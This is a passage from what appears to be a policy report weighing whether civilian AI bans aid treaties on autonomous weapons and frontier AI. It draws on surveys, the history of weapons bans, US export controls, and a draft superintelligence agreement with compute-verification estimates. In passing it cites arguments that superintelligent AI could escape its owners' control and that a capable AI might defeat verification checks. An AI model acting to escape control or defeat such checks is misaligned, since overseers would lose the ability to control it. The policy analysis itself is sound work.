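Five of the nine countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain) are subject to the EU's bans. But differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support for military AI, and the bans are one of many such differences. They are therefore unlikely to have had a large effect on opinion by January 2026, unless something else cancelled it out. Many respondents had probably never heard of the bans.

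### Majorities that did not decide policy

Public opposition does not reliably produce government support for a treaty. In the Ipsos survey, 58 percent of Russians opposed autonomous weapons, yet Russia has consistently voted against the UN resolutions. Opposition was 73 percent in Türkiye and 65 percent in Poland, but both governments abstained in 2025. France voted yes, although its public was among the least opposed.

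The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 American adults in the summer of 2025 and found that majorities of both parties favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. The US government voted against the UN resolution that November. Voters rarely choose a president or a party because of its position on drones, so a government can usually ignore a large majority that does not feel strongly about the issue.

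Soldiers might have more influence, and they don't necessarily want the weapons. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) found that military respondents were more opposed than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. The drone war in Ukraine may have changed their views since then.

### An experiment that would test the transfer claim

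No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people about an existing ban on a civilian use of AI changes their support for a ban on military AI. The closest is *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, a trial planned for May 2026 that randomly assigns about 1,500 American adults to scenarios about, for example, autonomous weapons or AI judges. This design can show whether people object to both uses, but not whether banning one makes them more willing to ban the other.

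To test this directly, researchers in an EU country could randomly divide respondents into four groups. Everyone would read a short description of social scoring and its dangers. Two groups would also read that the EU has banned social scoring and fines companies that break the ban, while the other two would read an unrelated passage of the same length. Since everyone reads about the dangers, any difference between the two pairs of groups should come from learning about the ban.

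One group in each pair then reads that rival states are building autonomous weapons and that these weapons protect soldiers. Everyone then says whether the country should join a treaty banning such weapons, even if its own armed forces want them. The survey could also include questions about a frontier capability ban and a ban on a weapon unrelated to AI. If the cue raised support for all three bans equally, it would only have made people more supportive of bans in general.

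The most important comparison is between the two groups that read the security argument. The number of people needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares supporting the treaty without and with the cue. The figure 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of finding an effect that isn't there, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. If half the people support the treaty without the cue, the sizes are roughly:

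| Effect of the cue | People per group | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 385 | 1,540 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 6,240 |
| 3 points | 4,350 | 17,400 |

An effect of five points would be a sensible target, because it is about a third of the shift in Gallup's poll and a much smaller effect would matter little in a real debate. Testing whether the security argument weakens the cue by five points would take about twice as many people in each group.

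A positive result would show that mentioning a ban can change an answer a few minutes later. The transfer claim is about governments over several years, so researchers should question people again after some weeks and repeat the experiment with defence officials and legislators. Those samples would be small, and with 150 officials in each of two groups, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 16 percentage points or more.

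## Earlier weapons bans: when military powers accepted limits and when they refused

Armies have given up some weapons and kept others, under negotiating rules that varied from case to case. Some talks gave every government a veto, and in some cases supporters of a ban left those talks and wrote a treaty by majority rule. Comparing these cases helps separate the consensus rule from the military value of the weapons as possible causes of the stall in Geneva.

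### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s, armed forces in about thirty countries were interested in lasers, mostly for measuring distances and guiding bombs. A laser can also destroy a tank's optical sensors or the eyes of its crew. Blinding people on purpose had little military value, because an army that can aim a laser at a soldier can usually shoot the soldier instead.

Sweden and Switzerland began to pursue a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, which the United States at first opposed. The Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on what lasers do to the eye, and tried to persuade governments privately rather than shame them. In September 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the United States then became one of the ban's main supporters.

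States adopted the ban the next month, as a CCW protocol. France and Germany had wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of war, but the United States and Britain succeeded in limiting the ban to weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept their other lasers, even those that might blind someone by accident.

No state has demonstrably used a banned laser in war, but the protocol's narrow wording makes compliance easy. In February 2023, the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding some Filipino sailors with a laser. The protocol does not forbid temporary blinding.

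### Anti-personnel mines

Armies saw mines as a cheap and effective way to protect borders and bases, so a ban would require them to give up more than the ban on lasers had. Campaigners challenged this view of mines with studies that found they had little effect on how wars ended. They also published hospital data and photographs of people who had lost limbs.

Russia, China and India opposed a complete ban. The United States supported one in principle but wanted to keep its mines in Korea.

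The CCW's parties acted first, tightening an existing protocol on landmines in May 1996. The new rules were stricter for "dumb" mines, which stay active indefinitely, than for "smart" mines, which destroy themselves. Five months later Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a total ban. Only states that supported a ban could vote in the talks that followed, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States asked for exceptions, did not get them and did not sign the treaty, which 122 states signed in December 1997.

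The parties have since destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them has almost stopped. Some governments outside the treaty also changed their behaviour. The United States laid almost no anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, although it gave some to Ukraine in 2024. Russia, also outside the treaty, has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022.

### Cluster munitions

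A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area. Armies valued it against airfields and columns of vehicles, and the largest armies had stockpiled millions. Many of the small bombs fail to explode on impact and kill civilians for years afterwards.

The United States, Russia, China and Israel opposed a ban on cluster munitions. At the CCW's review conference in 2006, only 25 states backed a declaration calling for one. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo anyway, and 107 of them adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

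The treaty exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition weighs more than four kilograms and "is designed to detect and engage a single target object". Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, for example, releases two submunitions that scan the ground with sensors and fire at a vehicle. The drafters treated a sensor that finds its own target as a safeguard for civilians. Such a shell may well fit the description of an autonomous weapon that states agreed on in 2026.

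In 2011 the military powers tried to get a weaker agreement through the CCW. The draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let states keep using many newer ones. American officials said it would require the United States to give up about two million weapons. About fifty governments, most of them bound by the 2008 treaty, rejected the draft because it would have given legal approval to weapons they had just outlawed, and the talks collapsed.

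Parties to the 2008 treaty have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, roughly 1.5 million munitions, and none is known to have used cluster munitions since joining. The failed protocol might therefore have removed more weapons than the treaty did, but armies would probably have scrapped many of the pre-1980 munitions anyway because of their age. Outside the treaty, Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

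### Chemical weapons

Gas caused more than a million casualties in the First World War but seldom decided a battle once soldiers had masks. In 1925 states banned its use in war, but many reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so the major powers kept large stocks. By the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tonnes.

Both superpowers delayed a ban on possessing chemical weapons. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections until 1987. The United States wanted to keep a small reserve and the right to retaliate, but President George H. W. Bush dropped both demands in May 1991. The ban was negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which is separate from the forum for the autonomous weapons talks but also works by consensus. Its members finished the text in 1992, and 193 states are now parties.

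The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and creates an organisation in The Hague to check that they comply. States declared about 72,000 tonnes of agents, and inspectors watched their destruction, which finished in July 2023. Inspectors also visit civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. A party that suspects cheating can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The host may cover equipment and limit access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. No party has demanded such an inspection, perhaps because accusing another government is awkward and the inspectors might find nothing.

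Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention has been good but incomplete. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later found that its air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine. Britain concluded that Russia had used a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury in 2018.

### Whether an earlier prohibition helped

None of these bans grew out of a civilian prohibition. Mines and cluster munitions could hardly have had one, because civilians do not use them. Lasers and toxic chemicals have civilian uses, such as eye surgery and fertiliser production, and those uses stayed legal. In the reverse of the transfer claim, governments banned chemical weapons first and then required civilian factories to accept inspections so that the ban would work.

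None of the four cases tested the transfer claim, so they can't refute it. They do show that states can agree on a weapons ban without a civilian ban.

Moral and legal norms about war did help. Campaigners against blinding lasers could appeal to a long-standing rule against causing unnecessary suffering, and most people fear going blind. Opponents of cluster munitions argued that they were effectively landmines, which an earlier campaign had already stigmatized. Revulsion against poison is much older than the chemical weapons ban, but neither it nor the 1899 Hague declaration against asphyxiating gas stopped Germany from releasing chlorine at Ypres in 1915.

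National restrictions often came before international ones. Belgium outlawed anti-personnel mines in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006, in both cases before the international treaty, and the Pentagon renounced blinding lasers weeks before the protocol banning them. These are the closest historical precedents for the way civilian AI bans are supposed to lead to international ones. But each restricted the government's own armed forces, which Europe's AI bans exempt. A diplomat could cite Belgium's law as proof that an army could do without mines, while the European ban on social scoring offers no such proof about military AI.

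### The forum or the norm

The mine ban is the main evidence for the argument that the consensus rule explains the stall. In May 1996 the CCW produced a weak text on mines, and in December 1997 122 states signed a total ban. The humanitarian evidence was much the same on both dates. The campaign had grown, but the biggest change was that Russia and China could no longer block the result. The history of cluster munitions is similar. On this view, the norm against autonomous weapons may already be strong enough for a treaty, and governments only need to negotiate it outside the CCW. This view fits the earlier calculation in which a few vetoes made a stall likely even when norms had a large effect.

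The list of states that joined each agreement supports a different reading.

| Agreement | Rule for deciding | United States, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Consensus | All three joined |
| CCW laser protocol, 1995 | Consensus | All three joined |
| CCW mine protocol, as amended in 1996 | Consensus | All three joined |
| Ottawa mine ban, 1997 | Two-thirds majority | None joined |
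| Cluster munition ban, 2008 | Two-thirds majority available | None joined |
| Draft CCW cluster protocol, 2011 | Consensus | Not adopted |

Changing the forum produced a treaty both times, but none of the three largest military powers joined either one. They joined the agreements they could veto. They gave up little in two of those agreements, because the laser protocol covered a weapon they did not need and the 1996 text let them keep their mines.

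The chemical weapons ban is the important exception. A forum that worked by consensus produced a complete ban with intrusive inspections, so the consensus rule does not make a strong treaty impossible. The rule lets a government block an agreement, but the government still needs a reason to do so. By 1992 Washington and Moscow had decided that they could do without chemical weapons, and nothing suggests that they have decided the same about autonomous weapons.

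A treaty without the main military powers would leave the most important part of the transfer claim untested, because the governments that most want autonomous weapons would not have joined.

Supporters of a separate treaty can reply that outsiders changed their behaviour after the mine ban, as the United States did for about three decades, and that the treaty camp includes more than small states with nothing to lose. According to Stop Killer Robots, some of the countries behind a joint paper that Brazil presented have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. Still, pressure on outsiders depends on others noticing a violation, which is harder with autonomous weapons than with mines. An autonomous drone can look exactly like a piloted one, while a mine leaves a casing and a recognisable wound.

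### States that left

No state withdrew from the mine ban for twenty-five years, or from the cluster munition treaty for more than a decade. The first withdrawals from both came during the war in Ukraine.

| State | Treaty | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | 6 March 2025 | Russia uses the weapon, so Lithuania should not limit its own defence |
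| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mines | June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | A greater military threat from Russia and Belarus |
| Finland | Mines | July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | A worse security environment and a long border with Russia |
| Poland | Mines | August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | The same threat that the Baltic states cited |

Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the mine treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and under its terms a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

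About 160 states remain in the mine treaty, but most of them have never needed mines and face no invasion, so their membership is weak evidence that the ban holds under threat. Seven parties share a land border with Russia and see it as a threat. Five of them have left, and Ukraine has tried to suspend the treaty. Only Norway has stayed in, arguing that weakening the ban would make it easier for others to use mines again. The threat clearly matters a great deal, but Norway's decision suggests that it does not alone determine whether a state stays.

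The withdrawals from the mine treaty are modest evidence against the transfer claim. All five states that left are in the European Union, where the first civilian AI bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Six weeks later, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the treaty. The civilian bans did not stop these governments from abandoning a military one, but the evidence is only modest because mines are not AI and the AI Act exempts defence. The withdrawals are better evidence that a government that fears for its territory can abandon a prohibition even when it is legally binding, popular and decades old.

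These withdrawals do not mean that a frightened government rejects every limit on weapons. Finland and Estonia left the mine treaty and still voted at the UN in November 2025 for the paragraph on future negotiations about autonomous weapons. They may have thought a ban that also bound Russia was worth having. (The vote also cost them very little.)

Campaigners have noticed the change in mood. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic guide to "campaigning in challenging times", explains how to adapt the methods behind the bans on mines and cluster munitions while keeping their principles.

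### Limits without a treaty

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest limit on military AI that the American and Chinese leaders have accepted together. They accepted it without a treaty, a vote or any way to verify compliance.

The statement also resembles the laser ban in that neither side gave up anything it wanted, since few leaders would let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It covers only that decision, so AI can still sort the radar data or rank the options that a president sees in the minutes before deciding. The statement is some evidence that rivals can agree about military AI, but very little evidence that they will give up something useful.

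A series of summits on "responsible AI in the military domain", known as REAIM, has tried to build broader voluntary rules.

| Summit | States endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The signatories in A Coruña included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The texts became more specific, from a general call to action in The Hague to a list of principles in Spain, and this probably reduced support for them. None of the texts created a legal duty. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the leaders in A Coruña that "unenforceable guidelines" were not enough.

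The summits are evidence that the consensus rule is not the only cause of the stall. No government at A Coruña could veto the declaration, and signing it carried no legal risk, yet the United States and China both declined. So did dozens of others, although 163 states voted in October of the same year for the CCW to move to negotiations. Some governments may have been more willing to vote for negotiations than to sign a declaration about what their own forces should do. Some may also have declined because the United States did.

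### Routes proposed since November

Diplomats and campaigners now disagree about how long to keep trying in the CCW. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the November conference, called the new mandate a "significant step forward", according to JURIST. The Red Cross regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate. The states that wanted a treaty accepted the mandate, although Stop Killer Robots had said before the conference that states should reject any mandate for less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources", according to Løvold.

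Løvold concluded after the conference that states serious about protections for people against AI weapons "will now have to pursue them elsewhere". *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, who takes a more patient view of the same idea. He says a process like the one Norway began in Oslo depends on whether the work of 2027 and 2028 produces meaningful results, and on whether the pro-treaty majority is then willing to act.

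The drawback of waiting until 2028 is that armies will buy more autonomous weapons in the meantime. Waiting would also break with the approach of earlier campaigns. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that opponents of mines and of cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed attempt. The campaign against autonomous weapons had stayed for two review conferences when the article was published, and has now stayed for a third.

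A separate process needs governments to organise it, and there are some candidates. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the October proposal for a protocol within a year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Four of the seven (Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) also belonged to the core group behind the cluster munition ban. None has yet offered to host treaty talks the way Canada and Norway did.

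The European Union may struggle to lead the weapons talks despite its civilian bans. Russia blocked the opening of the November conference over the EU's speaking rights, and Rauf told Deen that many delegations now regard the EU as "hypocritical" because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine and says much less about Gaza. If that view is common, the EU's civilian law may do little to persuade other countries to support a weapons treaty, whatever the law's merits.

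The UN General Assembly offers another route, which has worked before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined seven years later, a small exception to the pattern in the table of weapons bans. The United States signed but never ratified, and Russia did not join. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could also have a finished text by 2028 if the expert group fulfils its mandate.

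That possibility makes the next two years of drafting more useful than the mandate alone suggests. *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, recommends that states wanting an instrument build on the expert group's rolling text in whatever forum they prefer. Doing so risks carrying over the text's weaknesses. A majority free to write its own treaty would have to decide whether to restore what the group cut to satisfy Russia and the United States, such as the ban on manufacture.

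The parties could also stay in the CCW and vote, since nothing in the treaty requires consensus. JURIST reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the November conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 are parties and would vote yes, they would have more than a two-thirds majority. The obstacle is political, because Russia and the United States might leave or ignore the result, and governments that like having a veto on other subjects may not want to set a precedent for deciding by vote.

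### The case against copying earlier campaigns

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, think the campaign against autonomous weapons ran into difficulty before any vote because of the argument it chose. Opponents of mines and cluster munitions said those weapons could not tell civilians from soldiers, and the campaign has said much the same about autonomous weapons. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn that this argument makes the weapons acceptable once people believe they can make that distinction, and targeting software, unlike a mine, keeps improving. The exception in the cluster munition treaty illustrates the problem, since its drafters accepted submunitions that find their own targets partly because they were more discriminating.

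The paper also found differences between the campaign against autonomous weapons and those against lasers and mines. "Blinding is cruel" and "mines maim civilians" are simple messages about a recognisable object and a recognisable injury. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and switch on or off, and it leaves no characteristic wound. Campaigners therefore have trouble drawing the clear line they need between good and bad weapons.

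They proposed three changes for campaigners. The first was to argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. The second was to ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control and put less emphasis on a ban. The third was to try to introduce majority voting in the CCW before leaving it, because in 2020 only 30 parties supported a ban and no influential state was ready to lead.

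The advice on leaving is out of date because support is much broader than it was in 2020, though being open to a binding instrument is a weaker commitment than supporting a ban. The lack of a leader is still a problem.

Survey evidence exposes a weakness in the dignity argument. Among the Americans that Rosendorf and his co-authors studied, information about accuracy changed opinion far more than concern for dignity did. Rosert and Sauer could answer that campaigners therefore need to argue from dignity more often, before the technology improves further. They may be right, but the Geneva drafts have moved away from that argument, and the expert group dropped the reference to ethics from its 2026 report.

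Their proposal for a duty of human control looks stronger. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer describes regulation as a legally binding obligation to retain meaningful human control over the use of force, and considers it difficult but feasible. States have come closer to agreeing on this than on any new ban, although the United States prefers to speak of judgement rather than control. A duty also removes the need to sort weapons into categories, since it applies to how soldiers use them.

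If Rosert and Sauer are right about this, the transfer claim may be based on the wrong part of civilian law. The nearest civilian equivalent to a duty of human control is the AI Act's requirement that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A government could adopt that rule for weapons even if it had banned no civilian use of AI and did not intend to ban any military use.

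## Frontier capability bans: how far the weapons case carries over

A government can oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons and still want strict limits on frontier AI, as the United States did in 2026. It forced an American company to withdraw its two newest models, and four months later, in October, it voted against the UN resolution on the weapons talks.

### Three American measures

On 12 June the Commerce Department used national security export controls to stop Anthropic giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order applied only to foreign nationals, but the company disabled both models for every customer (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The department lifted the controls on 1 July. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude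 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would end up with the wrong people.

Also in June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not require licensing, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. It also reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew.

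The third measure is disputed. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. According to Digg's summary of a New York Times report, the NSA wanted any further research left to a small team coordinating with the agency. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA has since disputed reports that it requested a pause.

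These measures show that the American government treats frontier AI as a security asset. They also show that it is restricting frontier AI to protect its own security, though it has refused to restrict autonomous weapons by treaty.

But the restrictions mostly concern who else can have the technology. The export order did not stop American agencies from using the two models, and the government could lift it at any time. Even the reported pause would have let some code-breaking research continue under NSA oversight. These measures protected the kind of advantage that a frontier capability ban would require the government to give up.

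The measures also do not support the transfer claim, because officials justified them by citing the risk of foreign access, not any civilian ban.

### Whom the laws and proposals bind

Legislators have regulated frontier models in several places, but the three laws below do not ban a capability. The two proposals would.

| Text | What it does | Armed forces and intelligence services | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
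| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce serious risks | Outside the Act when the purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Outside the state's power | Took effect in January 2026 |
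| New York's RAISE Act | Creates similar duties | Outside the state's power | Signed in December 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced development | Unclear | Introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 |
| Draft international agreement | Bans large training runs and some research | Bound, with lighter inspections | Proposed by researchers in November 2025 |

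California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. That probably changes little, because states cannot regulate the federal armed forces anyway. A company that sells the same model to businesses and the Pentagon still has to publish its safety plan, so the state laws may affect military AI indirectly.

New York's legislature originally passed a bill closer to a frontier ban, which would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated a version much closer to California's, which appears to omit that prohibition.

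The American bill goes much further. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's two sponsors, Sanders and Casar, "no person or entity" could develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article opposed to the bill, adds that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One is the ability to automate AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers.

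The sponsors' summary does not mention the armed forces. American courts normally presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, so "no person or entity" may not cover the Pentagon, though "entity" might be broad enough to include it. Under the summary, a new federal agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as conducting "unauthorized cyberattacks". The word "unauthorized" could allow attacks that a president has authorized.

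Sanders and Casar compare their bill's maximum sentence of 20 years with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. American law forbids private citizens to build those weapons, while the government keeps thousands of them. A court or a later Congress could likewise interpret a ban on superintelligence as reserving the technology for the state. However, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and those would have to bind governments.

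*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest text on this point. It is a draft agreement by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Each state would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Its limits on training, chips and research have no military exemption. Military and intelligence data centres would get more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors, because the drafters expected security agencies to resist anything more intrusive.

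The CCW's protocols bind only the states that accept them, but the draft would also put pressure on states that don't join. Parties would deny them AI chips, impose sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt their projects by other means. The draft is based on the view that one country building superintelligence would endanger all the others, so no state can be allowed to opt out.

No government has adopted the only one of the five texts that would plainly bind armies. Civilian legislators have mostly left security agencies out of rules on frontier AI, as they did with the earlier bans on particular uses.

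### Four differences from autonomous weapons

Some differences between frontier AI and autonomous weapons could make a ban on frontier AI easier to agree on than the weapons talks suggest, but others could make it harder.

| | Autonomous weapons | Frontier capabilities | Effect on a frontier ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to the owner | Limited, and a commander can withdraw the weapon | Possibly catastrophic for superintelligence, small for many other abilities | Easier, if leaders believe in the danger |
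| Who can build it | Many states and companies | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Easier, but only with both countries |
| Checking compliance | Depends on software inside each weapon | Large training runs need visible hardware | Easier for limits on computing, hard for limits on abilities |
| Civilian and military versions | Share parts, but the weapon has no civilian use | Often the same model | Costlier to accept, simpler to enforce |

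### Danger to the owner

If an autonomous weapon hit its own side's troops, the army could stop using it. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion argues that superintelligent systems, by contrast, would pursue their own objectives, so even the country that built them could not use them as tools. If that is right, a government has a selfish reason to want them banned.

How strong the reason is depends on what leaders believe. Suppose a state gains V if it builds the system and keeps control, and loses L if it loses control. If q is the chance of losing control, building is a bad bet when:

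q > V / (V + L)

If the loss would be nine times as large as the gain, the state should hold back once the chance of loss passes 10 percent. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at about that level, though a minister who thought it was 1 percent would still want to build.

A state has less reason to hold back from building a frontier system if a rival is going to build it anyway. Losing control of the system would endanger every country, so a state that held back would face the danger without any of the gain. Two governments that feared this could therefore both want a treaty and still keep building until each could see that the other had stopped. With an ordinary weapon, a state may prefer to cheat even when it knows its rival is complying. That temptation is weaker with frontier systems, which is the best argument for expecting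 a frontier ban to be easier than a weapons ban.

Biological weapons are the closest precedent, because a disease can spread back to the country that released it. The United States renounced them in 1969, and a treaty banned them three years later but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. The danger to the owner probably helped states agree to the ban, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from violating it.

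There is little sign that the American or Chinese government fears its own AI this much. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither was concerned enough to agree to a halt. The American measures of 2026 mainly addressed what foreigners might do with the models, a different fear that leads more readily to secrecy than to a treaty.

The argument also applies to only some frontier capabilities. A code-breaking system endangers its owner mainly if someone else steals it or makes the same discovery. A government confident in its own security might want to keep that ability and stop others from getting it.

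### Who can build it

Scharre and Lamberth found in their history of arms control that limits are easier to achieve when few states have to agree. A limit on autonomous weapons would need agreement from many states because small companies can assemble the weapons from commercial parts.

Frontier AI still has a narrow supply chain. According to Scher and colleagues, the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print those processors. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff.

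In the earlier illustration of vetoes, a deal with five potential blockers had a 3 percent chance of success. With two, the chance is 25 percent. The numbers are invented, but a negotiation between two governments has fewer ways to fail.

A frontier ban would need both the United States and China, because without them it would leave most frontier development untouched. A treaty on mines, by contrast, could do some good without the United States, Russia or China. Scher and colleagues think an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

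The number of builders may not stay small, either. China has begun to produce its own AI chips. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained above the draft's limit by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so a new treaty could restrict further training but could not recall the copies already downloaded.

### What inspectors could see

A drone's autonomy lies in its software, which an army cannot safely show to inspectors. A frontier training run is much harder to hide because it uses thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

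The draft agreement uses this difference. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). States would have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could use cameras, power readings and visits to check what the chips were doing. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training a model needs much faster connections than running one.

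How well this would work depends on where governments set the limit. The table combines Scher and colleagues' views on finding hidden chips with the time a cluster of each size would need. It assumes, as they do in a similar calculation, that H100s run at half their top speed in a low-precision format.

| Hidden H100 chips | How hard to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
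| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Starting to become difficult | 4 months | 32 years |

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. To train such a model secretly, a state would need about 10,000 of these chips for four months, and intelligence services could probably find them. But a state could break the draft's lower limit with 100 chips in the same time. A limit near the frontier is therefore easier to check than a cautious one far below it.

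That advantage erodes as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the hidden 100 chips would be enough. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training. To enforce that ban, states would have to interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. This is harder than counting chips, and a few people working on a new idea could escape notice.

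Another part of the draft is already out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously help much with building better ones, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By November 2026, METR, which tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason. Inspectors would now also have to check what existing models were being used for, which Scher and colleagues admit requires more invasive controls.

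Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts trouble here, because inspections can reveal too much. Counting chips in a data centre is fairly safe, like counting warships. But above 10²² operations, the draft requires a state to show inspectors all its training code and data, which in a military data centre could be among its most valuable secrets. The lighter checks for sensitive sites reduce this risk, but they also make those sites the best place to cheat.

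The draft also contains a veto like the CCW's. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the agreement of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could refuse an inspection on its own territory. The other would still have its spies and satellites, and a refusal would itself look suspicious.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory because they doubt that states could reliably find secret data centres. They also warn that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat. Researchers are still cataloguing the options, most recently in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), but rival states have not tried such a system on each other. The evidence that frontier limits are easier to verify comes from engineering estimates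 and experience with missiles and nuclear material.

A ban on a particular ability, such as breaking encryption, would be much harder to check than a limit on computing, because a model that proves theorems for mathematicians may also be able to attack codes. Inspectors would have to test the model or read its output, and they would face the same problem as with a drone's software.

### Separating civilian and military versions

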